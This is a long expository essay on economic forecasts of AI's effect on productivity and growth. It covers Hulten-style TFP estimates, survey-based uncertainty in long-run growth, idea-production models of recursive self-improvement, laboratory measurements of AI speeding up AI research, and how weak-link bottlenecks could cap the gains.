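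- **Cost saving.** AI cuts the labour cost of an affected task by 27%, the average of a 40% saving in a writing experiment and a 14% gain in a customer-service study. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year figure to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check, and he expected AI to save less on harder ones. His estimates for GDP are higher, at roughly 1% to 1.5% over the decade, because higher productivity encourages investment. CBO's 0.1 points a year for AI is about one and a half times Acemoglu's initial TFP figure.

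The profitability estimate is probably the weakest of the three. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to build and train a system for one job, such as checking ingredients in a bakery. A firm can use the same language model for many tasks at little extra cost. That would make a larger share of tasks profitable, though some uses still need expensive integration with the firm's own records and software.

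Acemoglu's formula also limits how large the estimate can be. If AI cut costs by 14.4% in every task in the economy, TFP would rise by 14.4% over ten years, or about 1.4% a year, and the boost to growth would then end. Near-explosive growth would require far larger savings, repeated year after year. But Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, because a task's share of total cost changes when its price falls a lot. The tasks that AI doesn't improve then matter more, a limit covered in detail by growth models with essential tasks. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research. It suits a technology that makes existing work somewhat cheaper, so a low estimate isn't evidence against scenarios in which AI does something else.

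### The same formula with other inputs

Several later estimates fit the same formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), thought many of Acemoglu's inputs were too low and calculated a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. Francesco Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for the United States in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024). The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated a gain of 1.5% by 2035 in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025).

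The table shows each estimate as a share affected multiplied by a cost saving. Shares marked "implied" are the published result divided by the cost saving.

| Estimate | Share of output affected | Average cost saving | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% × 23% = 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | About 10% (implied) | About 14% | 1.5% | 0.15 |
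| OECD, low | About 35% × 23% = 8% | 30% | About 2.5% | 0.25 |
| OECD, high | About 50% × 40% = 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | About 30% (implied) | About 23% | 6.8% | 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel, high | 68% × 80% = 54% | About 23% | 12.4% | 1.24 |

The share of output affected accounts for most of the differences. Aghion and Bunel's highest estimate is 19 times Acemoglu's, with a share 12 times as large and a cost saving only 1.6 times as large. The share is larger because they count more tasks as exposed to AI (68% instead of 19.9%) and expect firms to find AI profitable for more of those tasks (80% instead of 23%). Each change multiplies the result by about 3.5. So these economists disagree about what AI can do and how much firms will use it. They largely agree on how much it will save on each affected task.

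Penn Wharton estimates that generative AI could substantially affect about 40% of GDP, twice Acemoglu's exposure figure, but it expects adoption to take decades. Its implied share of 10% means firms apply AI to only about a quarter of the exposed work by 2035. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, then fades once most firms have adopted the technology. Gaudette and Moller applied CBO's rules for budget estimates to Penn Wharton's productivity gains and found that GDP would be about 1.9% higher by 2035, roughly twice the effect CBO itself estimates for AI.

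Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without the formula, by assuming that AI would raise productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s or computers did in the United States around 2000. This gives an increase of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The comparison avoids guessing which tasks AI will affect, but it assumes that AI's effect will be as large as those of two of the most successful technologies in modern history, and no larger.

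Even the highest estimate in the table would raise CBO's 1.8% growth projection to only about 3%, which is close to the administration's forecast and a tenth of the threshold for explosive growth.

### Exposure estimates from the time of GPT-4

Most of these calculations rely on exposure ratings from early 2023. Eloundou and colleagues asked people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. They found that a model could do this for about 15% of tasks on its own, and for 47% to 56% with additional software built around it. Much of that software now exists, and models can carry out long tasks that GPT-4 couldn't. The estimates of cost savings are also dated, because they come from writing and customer-service studies that used even earlier models.

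*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. The typical time saving was about 80%, three times Acemoglu's figure for savings in labour costs. Using Hulten's theorem, the paper calculated that universal adoption of existing models over ten years would raise labour productivity growth by 1.8 points a year and TFP growth by about 1.1 points. In January 2026, Anthropic cut its estimate of the labour productivity gain to about 1 point to account for tasks on which Claude fails.

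Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high number, and its method probably overstates the saving. It relies on Claude's own assessment of the value of its work, and people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. The estimate also leaves out the time people spend checking the answers, and its assumption that everyone will adopt AI within ten years is generous. But if we replace Acemoglu's 27% labour saving with 80% and keep his 4.6% share of work affected, his estimate triples to about 2% over the decade, which is still small. The share of work affected also has to rise for the effect to be large.

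Newer measures of exposure don't all give higher figures. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), from researchers at MIT and elsewhere, estimates that existing AI tools can perform skills worth 11.7% of American wages. This is lower than Acemoglu's 19.9% because it measures what existing tools can do, not what a language model might speed up. These measures are useful for comparing occupations, but their overall level depends heavily on how exposure is defined. If AI can handle year-long projects by 2030, as some people expect, none of them would be a suitable forecast for the following decade.

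### How uncertain economists are about long-run growth

Some economists have tried to measure how uncertain growth is over much longer periods than budget forecasts cover, mainly for use in climate policy. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus combined a survey of growth experts with a statistical analysis in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (2018). The median forecast for growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

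A standard deviation this large means that economists are unsure of the trend itself, because good and bad years around a known trend would mostly cancel out over ninety years. Over that period, income per person would multiply by 6.5 at 2.1% annual growth, by 2.4 at 1.0% (one standard deviation lower), and by 17 at 3.2% (one standard deviation higher).

Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson reached a similar view from data alone in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022). Their model covers income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. It allows growth trends to drift and uses information from one country to improve the forecast for another. Its ranges for growth over the next hundred years are still very wide.

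A range of this kind still implies a very low probability of a singularity. Suppose the world grows by 2.1% a year for eighty years and then by 30% a year for the last ten. Growth over the ninety years would average 4.9%, about 2.5 standard deviations above the median. On a bell curve, the chance of an average that high is about 0.6%. An earlier take-off would be even less likely on the same curve. However, neither study was designed to estimate so small a probability. A data set that starts in 1900 contains no example of a change like the Industrial Revolution, and a standard deviation from a survey reflects the experts' ordinary range more than their views on extreme events. The 0.6% also depends on the bell curve, and a distribution with fatter tails would give a higher probability from the same survey.

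### The Dallas Fed's chart and the case for baselines

In 2025 Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr put both kinds of forecast on one chart in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The chart shows American GDP per person since 1870 and extends it to 2050 in four scenarios. The first continues the trend of about 1.9% growth a year. In the second, AI adds a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth for a decade, and the line is hard to tell apart from the trend. GDP per person shoots upwards in the third, a "benign" singularity, and falls to zero in the fourth because AI causes human extinction.

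Wynne and Derr consider the modest boost more likely and see little evidence for giving much weight to either singularity. In the chart, they acknowledge that the extreme outcomes are conceivable, but they don't assign probabilities to the four lines, so the chart doesn't help a reader decide how much to prepare for those outcomes.

The steadiness of American growth is the best argument for using its long-run trend as a baseline. Income per person has stayed close to a single trend through electrification, two world wars, the Depression and the spread of computers. Over shorter periods, official forecasts have often been wrong by a wide margin. But anyone who predicted that electrification or computers would permanently accelerate growth would also have been wrong, so it is reasonable to ask for strong evidence before predicting that AI will.

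CBO uses its baseline economic forecast mainly to project the budget and estimate what proposed laws would cost, and Congress needs a common starting point for comparing them. According to Huxiu, each 0.1 percentage point of productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. If CBO added a full percentage point of productivity growth for AI, projected borrowing would fall by roughly $3 trillion. Congress might then spend that money, and the debt would remain if the growth never came.

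These arguments justify the central forecast, but not leaving out the alternatives. CBO names AI as one of the main uncertainties in its outlook, and the White House's economists cite studies in which AI raises GDP by between 1% and more than 45%. Neither puts a probability on the upper end. CBO does publish scenarios showing how faster or slower TFP growth would affect federal debt, and the Budget Lab at Yale has gone further by running the AI scenarios from Karger and colleagues' survey through a budget model. Gaudette and Moller report that in the middle scenario, AI reduces the deficit by 1.6% of GDP by 2035. The reduction is about half as large once the Budget Lab allows for people leaving the labour force and for spending on displaced workers. Budget offices could model explosive growth in the same way and publish the results beside the baseline, without changing the number that Congress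 uses.

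## When automated research would make growth explode

Official growth projections take the pace of technical progress as given. The argument for an intelligence explosion is about what would happen if machines set that pace. The mathematician I. J. Good made it in 1965 from only a few premises:

1. People will build an "ultraintelligent" machine, which surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
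2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine can design a better one still.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In 1993 Vernor Vinge added a premise about speed. People solve problems far faster than natural selection does because they can try out ideas in their heads, and Vinge expected more intelligent machines to outpace people in the same way.

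Good's conclusion also needs the premise that improvements don't become harder to find faster than machines become better at finding them. Otherwise, every machine might be able to design a better one, but each improvement might take longer than the last, and progress would continue forever without exploding. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and use growth theory to work out when the premise holds.

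### How research produces technology

Economists describe research with an idea production function:

d*Q*/d*t* = *q* × *R*^*λ* × *Q*^*φ*

Here *Q* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *q* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how well researchers work in parallel. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *φ* measures how existing technology affects further progress. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

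Dividing both sides by *Q* gives the growth rate of technology:

*g* = *q* × *R*^*λ* / *Q*^(1−*φ*)

More research effort raises growth, while a higher level of technology lowers it as long as *φ* is below 1. Growth is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate, which happens when

*g* = *r* × (growth rate of research effort), where *r* = *λ*/(1−*φ*)

The number of human researchers grows slowly, so technology does too. With *r* at 1/3 and research effort growing by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.3% a year. If technology grows faster than that for a while, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top, and growth slows again. If research effort stops growing, technical progress gradually fades.

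Now suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *Q*. The growth rate is then proportional to *Q*^(*λ*+*φ*−1). If *r* is above 1, this exponent is positive and growth accelerates. This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with *B* equal to *λ* + *φ* − 1. Each doubling of cumulative research effort produces *r* doublings of software, so when *r* is above 1, doubling the research more than doubles the software, which then more than doubles the research.

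### A fading loop and an accelerating one

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the American economy needs more and more research to keep productivity growing. Their estimates imply an economy-wide *r* of about 0.32, which corresponds roughly to a *λ* of 1 and a *φ* of −2. The table compares this case with two others, assuming that research effort rises in step with technology and that the first doubling takes a year.

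| *λ* and *φ* | *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −2 | 1/3 | 1 year | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | Never end |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Never end |
| 1 and 1/3 | 1.5 | 1 year | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4.8 years |

With Bloom's figures, full automation speeds up technological progress at first, but the effect soon fades, and five doublings take 341 years. With an *r* of 1.5, infinitely many doublings would take less than five years in total, though real software would reach some physical limit first.

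Whether growth accelerates depends only on *r*, but how fast it accelerates also depends on the individual values of *λ* and *φ*. A *λ* of 0.5 and a *φ* of 2/3 also give an *r* of 1.5, but each doubling is then only 11% shorter than the one before, and the time to infinity is about nine years.

### Estimates of *r* for software

We can rearrange the formula for steady growth to estimate *r*, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure efficiency by how little computation it takes to train an AI system to a given level. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so *r* is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, which is the borderline between growth that fades and growth that explodes.

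Other published estimates of software progress lead to very different answers. The table uses the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list and keeps their assumption that research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
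| Initial training in general | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have been growing two- to threefold a year. If total effort only doubled each year, the middle row would give an *r* of 1.6 instead of 1.0. No laboratory publishes how it divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI agents, so outsiders can't tell how fast total effort is growing. The *r* for software is probably closer to 1 than the economy-wide figure is, but nobody knows whether it is above or below 1.

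Even a reliable estimate from the past might not apply after automation. Laboratories have been adding chips as well as people, and OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the chips for experiments stay fixed, research effort may grow much more slowly than software improves. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

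### Output that pays for research and machines

Software research is only one route by which growth could feed on itself. Higher output also pays for more research and more machines, and this second loop can produce an explosion even if *r* is well below 1. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu explain how in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They write output as

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*β*

where *A* is TFP, *K* is capital, including any machines that do the work of people, and *β* measures how strongly output responds to capital.

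If output doubles, and spending on research and machines doubles with it, the extra research adds *r* doublings of technology and the extra machines add *β* doublings of output. When *r* + *β* is above 1, each doubling of output leads to more than one further doubling, and growth accelerates.

When people do most of the work, *β* is about one third, capital's usual share of income. Adding Bloom's 0.32 gives 0.65, which is too low for acceleration. But if machines can do everything people do, doubling the machines doubles the economy, so *β* is close to 1 and the total is about 1.32. The threshold for *β* is 0.68, so growth could accelerate even if doubling the machines somewhat less than doubled the economy. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) similarly finds that technology and output go to infinity in finite time once the automation of production and research passes a certain level.

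The condition shows whether growth would accelerate, but not how soon it would reach 30% a year. Much depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated growth using a model without technical progress, in which the economy only builds more AI workers and capital. They assumed that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and calculated that hardware with the same computing power cost about $15,000 in 2023. At that price, output would grow by more than 30% a year if the economy invested at least 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate for a Western country.

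If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, the hardware costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would cut that cost tenfold in roughly eight years. The calculation also leaves out robots and assumes that a surge in demand wouldn't make chips more expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu don't strongly endorse its result. It is better evidence that explosive growth doesn't need a research breakthrough every year than that growth would reach 30%.

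### A singularity within six years

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of loop in one model. The modeled economy has several research sectors, and progress in each can speed up research in the others.

A made-up example with two sectors shows why these links matter. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises yearly progress in software by 0.8% and in chips by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises yearly progress in chips by 0.8% and in software by 0.3%. On its own, each sector's growth would slow, because 0.8 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1%, so growth in both accelerates. For any number of sectors, economists can put these effects into a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which is 1.1 in this example. Growth is explosive if the eigenvalue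 exceeds 1. Economists can also include output in the matrix, since it pays for research, chips and data.

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years.

The assumption of full automation matters most. The simulation's six years start when AI can do all software research, and the simulation doesn't predict when that will be. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of full automation by 2035, and a 25% chance that the simulation is right about what follows, then her chance of a singularity by 2041 through this route is 10%.

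The returns to research matter nearly as much. If the software loop is close to the borderline, a small contribution from elsewhere can push the total above 1, which probably explains why 5% automation in the other sectors is enough. If *r* for software were 0.4, the other loops would have to contribute far more. The simulation is calibrated to recent trends, so it also assumes that the fast progress of the past few years indicates how research would go without people.

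Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That is a demanding condition because essential tasks that AI can't yet do could slow everything else down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by the economist Philip Trammell, who argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over the research. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues also say that the boost to the wider economy depends on deploying the new intelligence throughout it.

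### Whether the loops are strong enough yet

Cunningham's team asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating today if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. Halperin helped write both their paper and the simulation, and both build on the same theory, so they aren't really rivals. The paper measures present conditions, while the simulation starts from full automation.

They multiply three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

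(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of AI capability) × (points of capability per unit of software efficiency)

They set the return to research, *r*, at 1, and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their figure for the last term is 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle term then has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

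Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at roughly 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. The product of the three numbers is therefore about 0.6, and the loop isn't self-sustaining.

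The true figure could well be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. A twofold gain would mean only 4% a point. Human work is also only one part of research, so making people four times as productive raises total research effort by less than fourfold. At a constant rate per point, engineers would have needed about an elevenfold gain to reach the threshold.

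Other plausible inputs reverse the conclusion. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% figure. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%.

A second method in the same paper makes an early explosion look less likely. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which represents how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. For the product to reach 0.15, laboratories would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. The inputs are old, though, and come from studies that used different tasks.

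The calibration leaves out the economic loop because Cunningham and colleagues expect that loop to work more slowly. With the software loop at 0.6, the economic loops would have to add 0.4. AI companies already use investors' money and growing revenue to buy more chips, so AI can keep improving quickly for years without a self-sustaining loop. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

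### What the laboratories have measured

The most uncertain part of the loop is how much improvements in AI speed up AI research. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Cunningham and colleagues collected the following figures from 2026.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using Claude | About fourfold | Anthropic's staff, about themselves |
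| Code merged per engineer per day | About eight times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| How often the model's research decisions beat those of human researchers | 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing used to run coding models | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain from using AI | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, from a survey of technical workers |

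METR is independent of the laboratories, and its survey gives the smallest gain. The survey also relies on workers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong, so even this lower figure deserves some doubt. The workers may also have had weaker models or different jobs from Anthropic's staff.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, because AI may write longer programs or ones that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. OpenAI's figure measures spending on AI and could reflect a very small starting share. The comparison of research decisions is the most relevant to the model, because people have so far mostly chosen the next experiment themselves. A rise from 50% to 64% is substantial, but Anthropic tested its own product.

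AI is very likely speeding up its own development to some extent, as these figures all suggest.

Forecasts of what happens next depend on which event is being forecast. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing (chips and software combined) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also give a 60% chance, but of a software explosion that compresses more than three years of recent AI progress into one year. Their figure assumes that AI has already taken over AI research, so it can't be compared directly with the METR and Clark forecasts.

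### Research that more agents can't speed up

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects friction to keep AI progress closer to linear than explosive. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that a researcher gains a great deal from running three or four AI agents, but that few people could find useful work for 300 every day. Copies of one model also tend to propose the same ideas. In the idea production function, this amounts to a low *λ*. Lambert also cites Amdahl's law from computing, which implies that if a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence at the old speed, adding agents can't make the whole project more than ten times as fast.

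He also thinks that agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. This is an informed judgement from inside the field, but he assumes that people will keep supervising the agents, and full automation would end that supervision.

Cunningham and colleagues show how such limits could turn an explosion into a short spurt. Suppose training a model has two steps, each using half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no computation at all, total efficiency would no more than double.

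AI progress could also accelerate on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding and much of mathematics, but remain slow on everything else. Software research might then advance rapidly with little effect on GDP.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's odds

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and judge how likely each is to prevent it. The table gives six of them.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
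|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions would have to hold almost everywhere for decades, against huge incentives | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Output could grow about 100-fold before land and energy ran out | Unlikely |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | A delay of more than 30–40 years is implausible, and the last tasks add the most output | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to use without supervision | People would have to keep a large share of highly essential tasks | Unlikely |
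| Research is harder than expected | Cheap AI workers could raise growth without much new technology | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors in GDP have been small, and agencies would adapt | Unlikely |

The reply about land and energy leaves room for only a brief period of explosive growth, because output growing at 30% a year would multiply by 100 in under 18 years. On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery secret between the 1780s and the 1840s, despite banning exports. But AI depends on large, visible data centres, which are easier to block than the smuggling of blueprints. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

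Objections that are each unlikely to rule out explosive growth could together be likely to do so. If each of the nine objections independently had a 10% chance of preventing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 61%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against this calculation because the objections overlap. Several matter only if the tasks left to people are highly essential, so they would tend to succeed or fail together.

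Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even". They advise against high confidence in this estimate, partly because it applies economic models to conditions that nobody has observed. They give no odds for earlier dates. A 50% chance spread evenly from 2023 to 2100 is about 0.9% a year, or a little over one in five by 2050.

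## Why bottlenecks and slow adoption can hold growth down

Several objections that Erdil and Besiroglu consider depend on how much the economy would still need the tasks that AI can't do. Economists call an essential task that improves slowly a weak link. The idea owes a lot to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of production. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that the theory is named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One brittle part destroyed a shuttle whose other parts worked. In an economy with weak links, AI could become extremely good at most tasks and still raise output only a little.

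A separate limit is time, because firms may take decades to reorganise around a technology that already works.

### How easily one task can replace another

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant that doubles its cooks but keeps the same waiters can serve a few more meals, though nowhere near twice as many, so *σ* between cooking and serving is low. Economists often write output as

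*Y*^(−*k*) = *α*₁*Y*₁^(−*k*) + *α*₂*Y*₂^(−*k*) + …, where *k* = (1−*σ*)/*σ*

Here *Y*₁ is the amount of the first task, *α*₁ is its weight, and likewise for the other tasks. When *σ* is below 1, *k* is positive, so having more of a task makes its term smaller. The scarcest tasks have the largest terms and mostly determine output.

The table shows an economy with two equally important tasks. Only the first one improves, and output starts at 1.

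| *σ* | First task doubles | First task rises tenfold | First task becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | Unlimited |

With *σ* at 0.3, a tenfold improvement captures nearly all of the possible gain. Further improvement adds almost nothing to economic output, even if it greatly raises benchmark scores. If *σ* is 1 or higher, unlimited improvement in a single task is enough to make output infinite.

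### The gain from making some tasks infinitely productive

The same equation gives the most that AI could add by taking over some tasks completely. Dividing both sides by *Y*^(−*k*) turns the terms into fractions that add up to 1. In a competitive economy, each fraction equals its task's share of total costs.

Now suppose that tasks with a combined cost share of *s* become infinitely productive. Their terms fall to zero, and the right-hand side drops from 1 to 1 − *s*. If the amount of every other task stays the same, (new output / old output)^(−*k*) = 1 − *s*, and therefore

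new output / old output = (1/(1−*s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*))

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this formula to software, at about 2% of American GDP, and to cognitive work, which the paper puts at half of all wages, or one third of GDP. The table adds two larger shares and gives the factor that would multiply output in each case.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
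|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.38 |
| 90% of the economy | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% of the economy | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Unlimited free software would therefore add 2% to GDP at a *σ* of 0.5. Unlimited cognitive work would add 19% at a *σ* of 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti report 18%), 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75. Spread over ten years, even the 19% gain would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, as much as all the growth CBO projects.

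Most of the gain comes from perfecting the last part of the economy. At a *σ* of 0.3, perfecting the first 90% adds 1.7 times today's output, and perfecting the next 9% adds another 4.5 times. Modest growth while AI can do most tasks would therefore be weak evidence against much faster growth later.

The formula also assumes displaced workers stay idle, so it understates the gain. Suppose AI takes over cognitive work and all those workers move to the remaining human tasks, where they are as productive as the people already there. Labour on those tasks doubles, so their term shrinks from 0.33 to about 0.07. Adding the unchanged third that goes to capital gives 0.40, and output rises by 48% instead of 19%. Accountants probably wouldn't make equally good electricians or nurses, so the true gain would be between these two figures.

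### Evidence for a low elasticity

Jones and Tonetti use a *σ* of 0.3, mainly because of research on how easily firms substitute capital for labour. A review of that research supports an average of 0.3, while two other studies put it at 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. These estimates are an upper limit for *σ*, because firms can also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes labour and capital look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. But if the upper limit is 0.7, *σ* could be well above 0.3. At 0.7, unlimited cognitive work would add 158% to GDP.

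Their other evidence comes from computers. The share of American business income that pays for information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s. This fits *σ* below 1, where an input's share of income falls as the input becomes more plentiful. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains the intuition with the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The income data come from a 2024 release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

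All this evidence comes from past technologies and fairly gradual changes. The formula extends it to a case where a third of the economy becomes free, and *σ* might be higher or lower there than any value economists have measured.

### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do a task, and firms automate it once machines become the cheaper option. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people. This gives

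TFP growth = general improvement + capital share × (how much faster machines improve than people)

where general improvement covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity. For American private business since 1950, the figures are −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. Nearly all productivity growth therefore came from having machines do more and more of the work.

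These numbers depend on the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. The two economists therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By its estimates, machines did 33% of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, with firms automating about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while the existing kinds of machine kept improving, at least 87% of TFP growth since then would not have happened.

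The historical finding depends on ChatGPT's judgement of how people worked in years such as 1957. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and have not yet repeated it enough times to calculate a margin of error. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, the lower bound on machines' advantage over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, leaving very little for automation to explain.

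### Two simulations of the future

The second half of the paper simulates what happens if automation also speeds up research. Output funds research, better ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The idea production function uses Bloom's estimates, with an *r* of one third. One simulation assumes that AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, and the other assumes that machines everywhere start improving as fast as they have in the computer industry.

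| | Private-business pattern | Computer-industry pattern |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060 |
| Strength of the feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |

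As with the loops described earlier, growth explodes if the feedback is stronger than 1. Private business falls just short. Its growth would eventually settle at about 19% a year, but only in the very distant future. The feedback also depends on *σ*, and Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for it:

feedback ≈ (0.5% + automation rate/(1−*σ*)) / 3%

With an automation rate of 1.7%, this gives about 1 when *σ* is 0.3 and 1.3 when *σ* is 0.5. So a moderate change in *σ* would put even the slow simulation on a path to an explosion, though probably a slow one.

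The computer-industry simulation is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast. It starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, and assumes the whole economy behaves like its fastest-improving part. Even so, the simulated economy takes about forty years to reach infinity, because people still do some essential tasks for most of that time.

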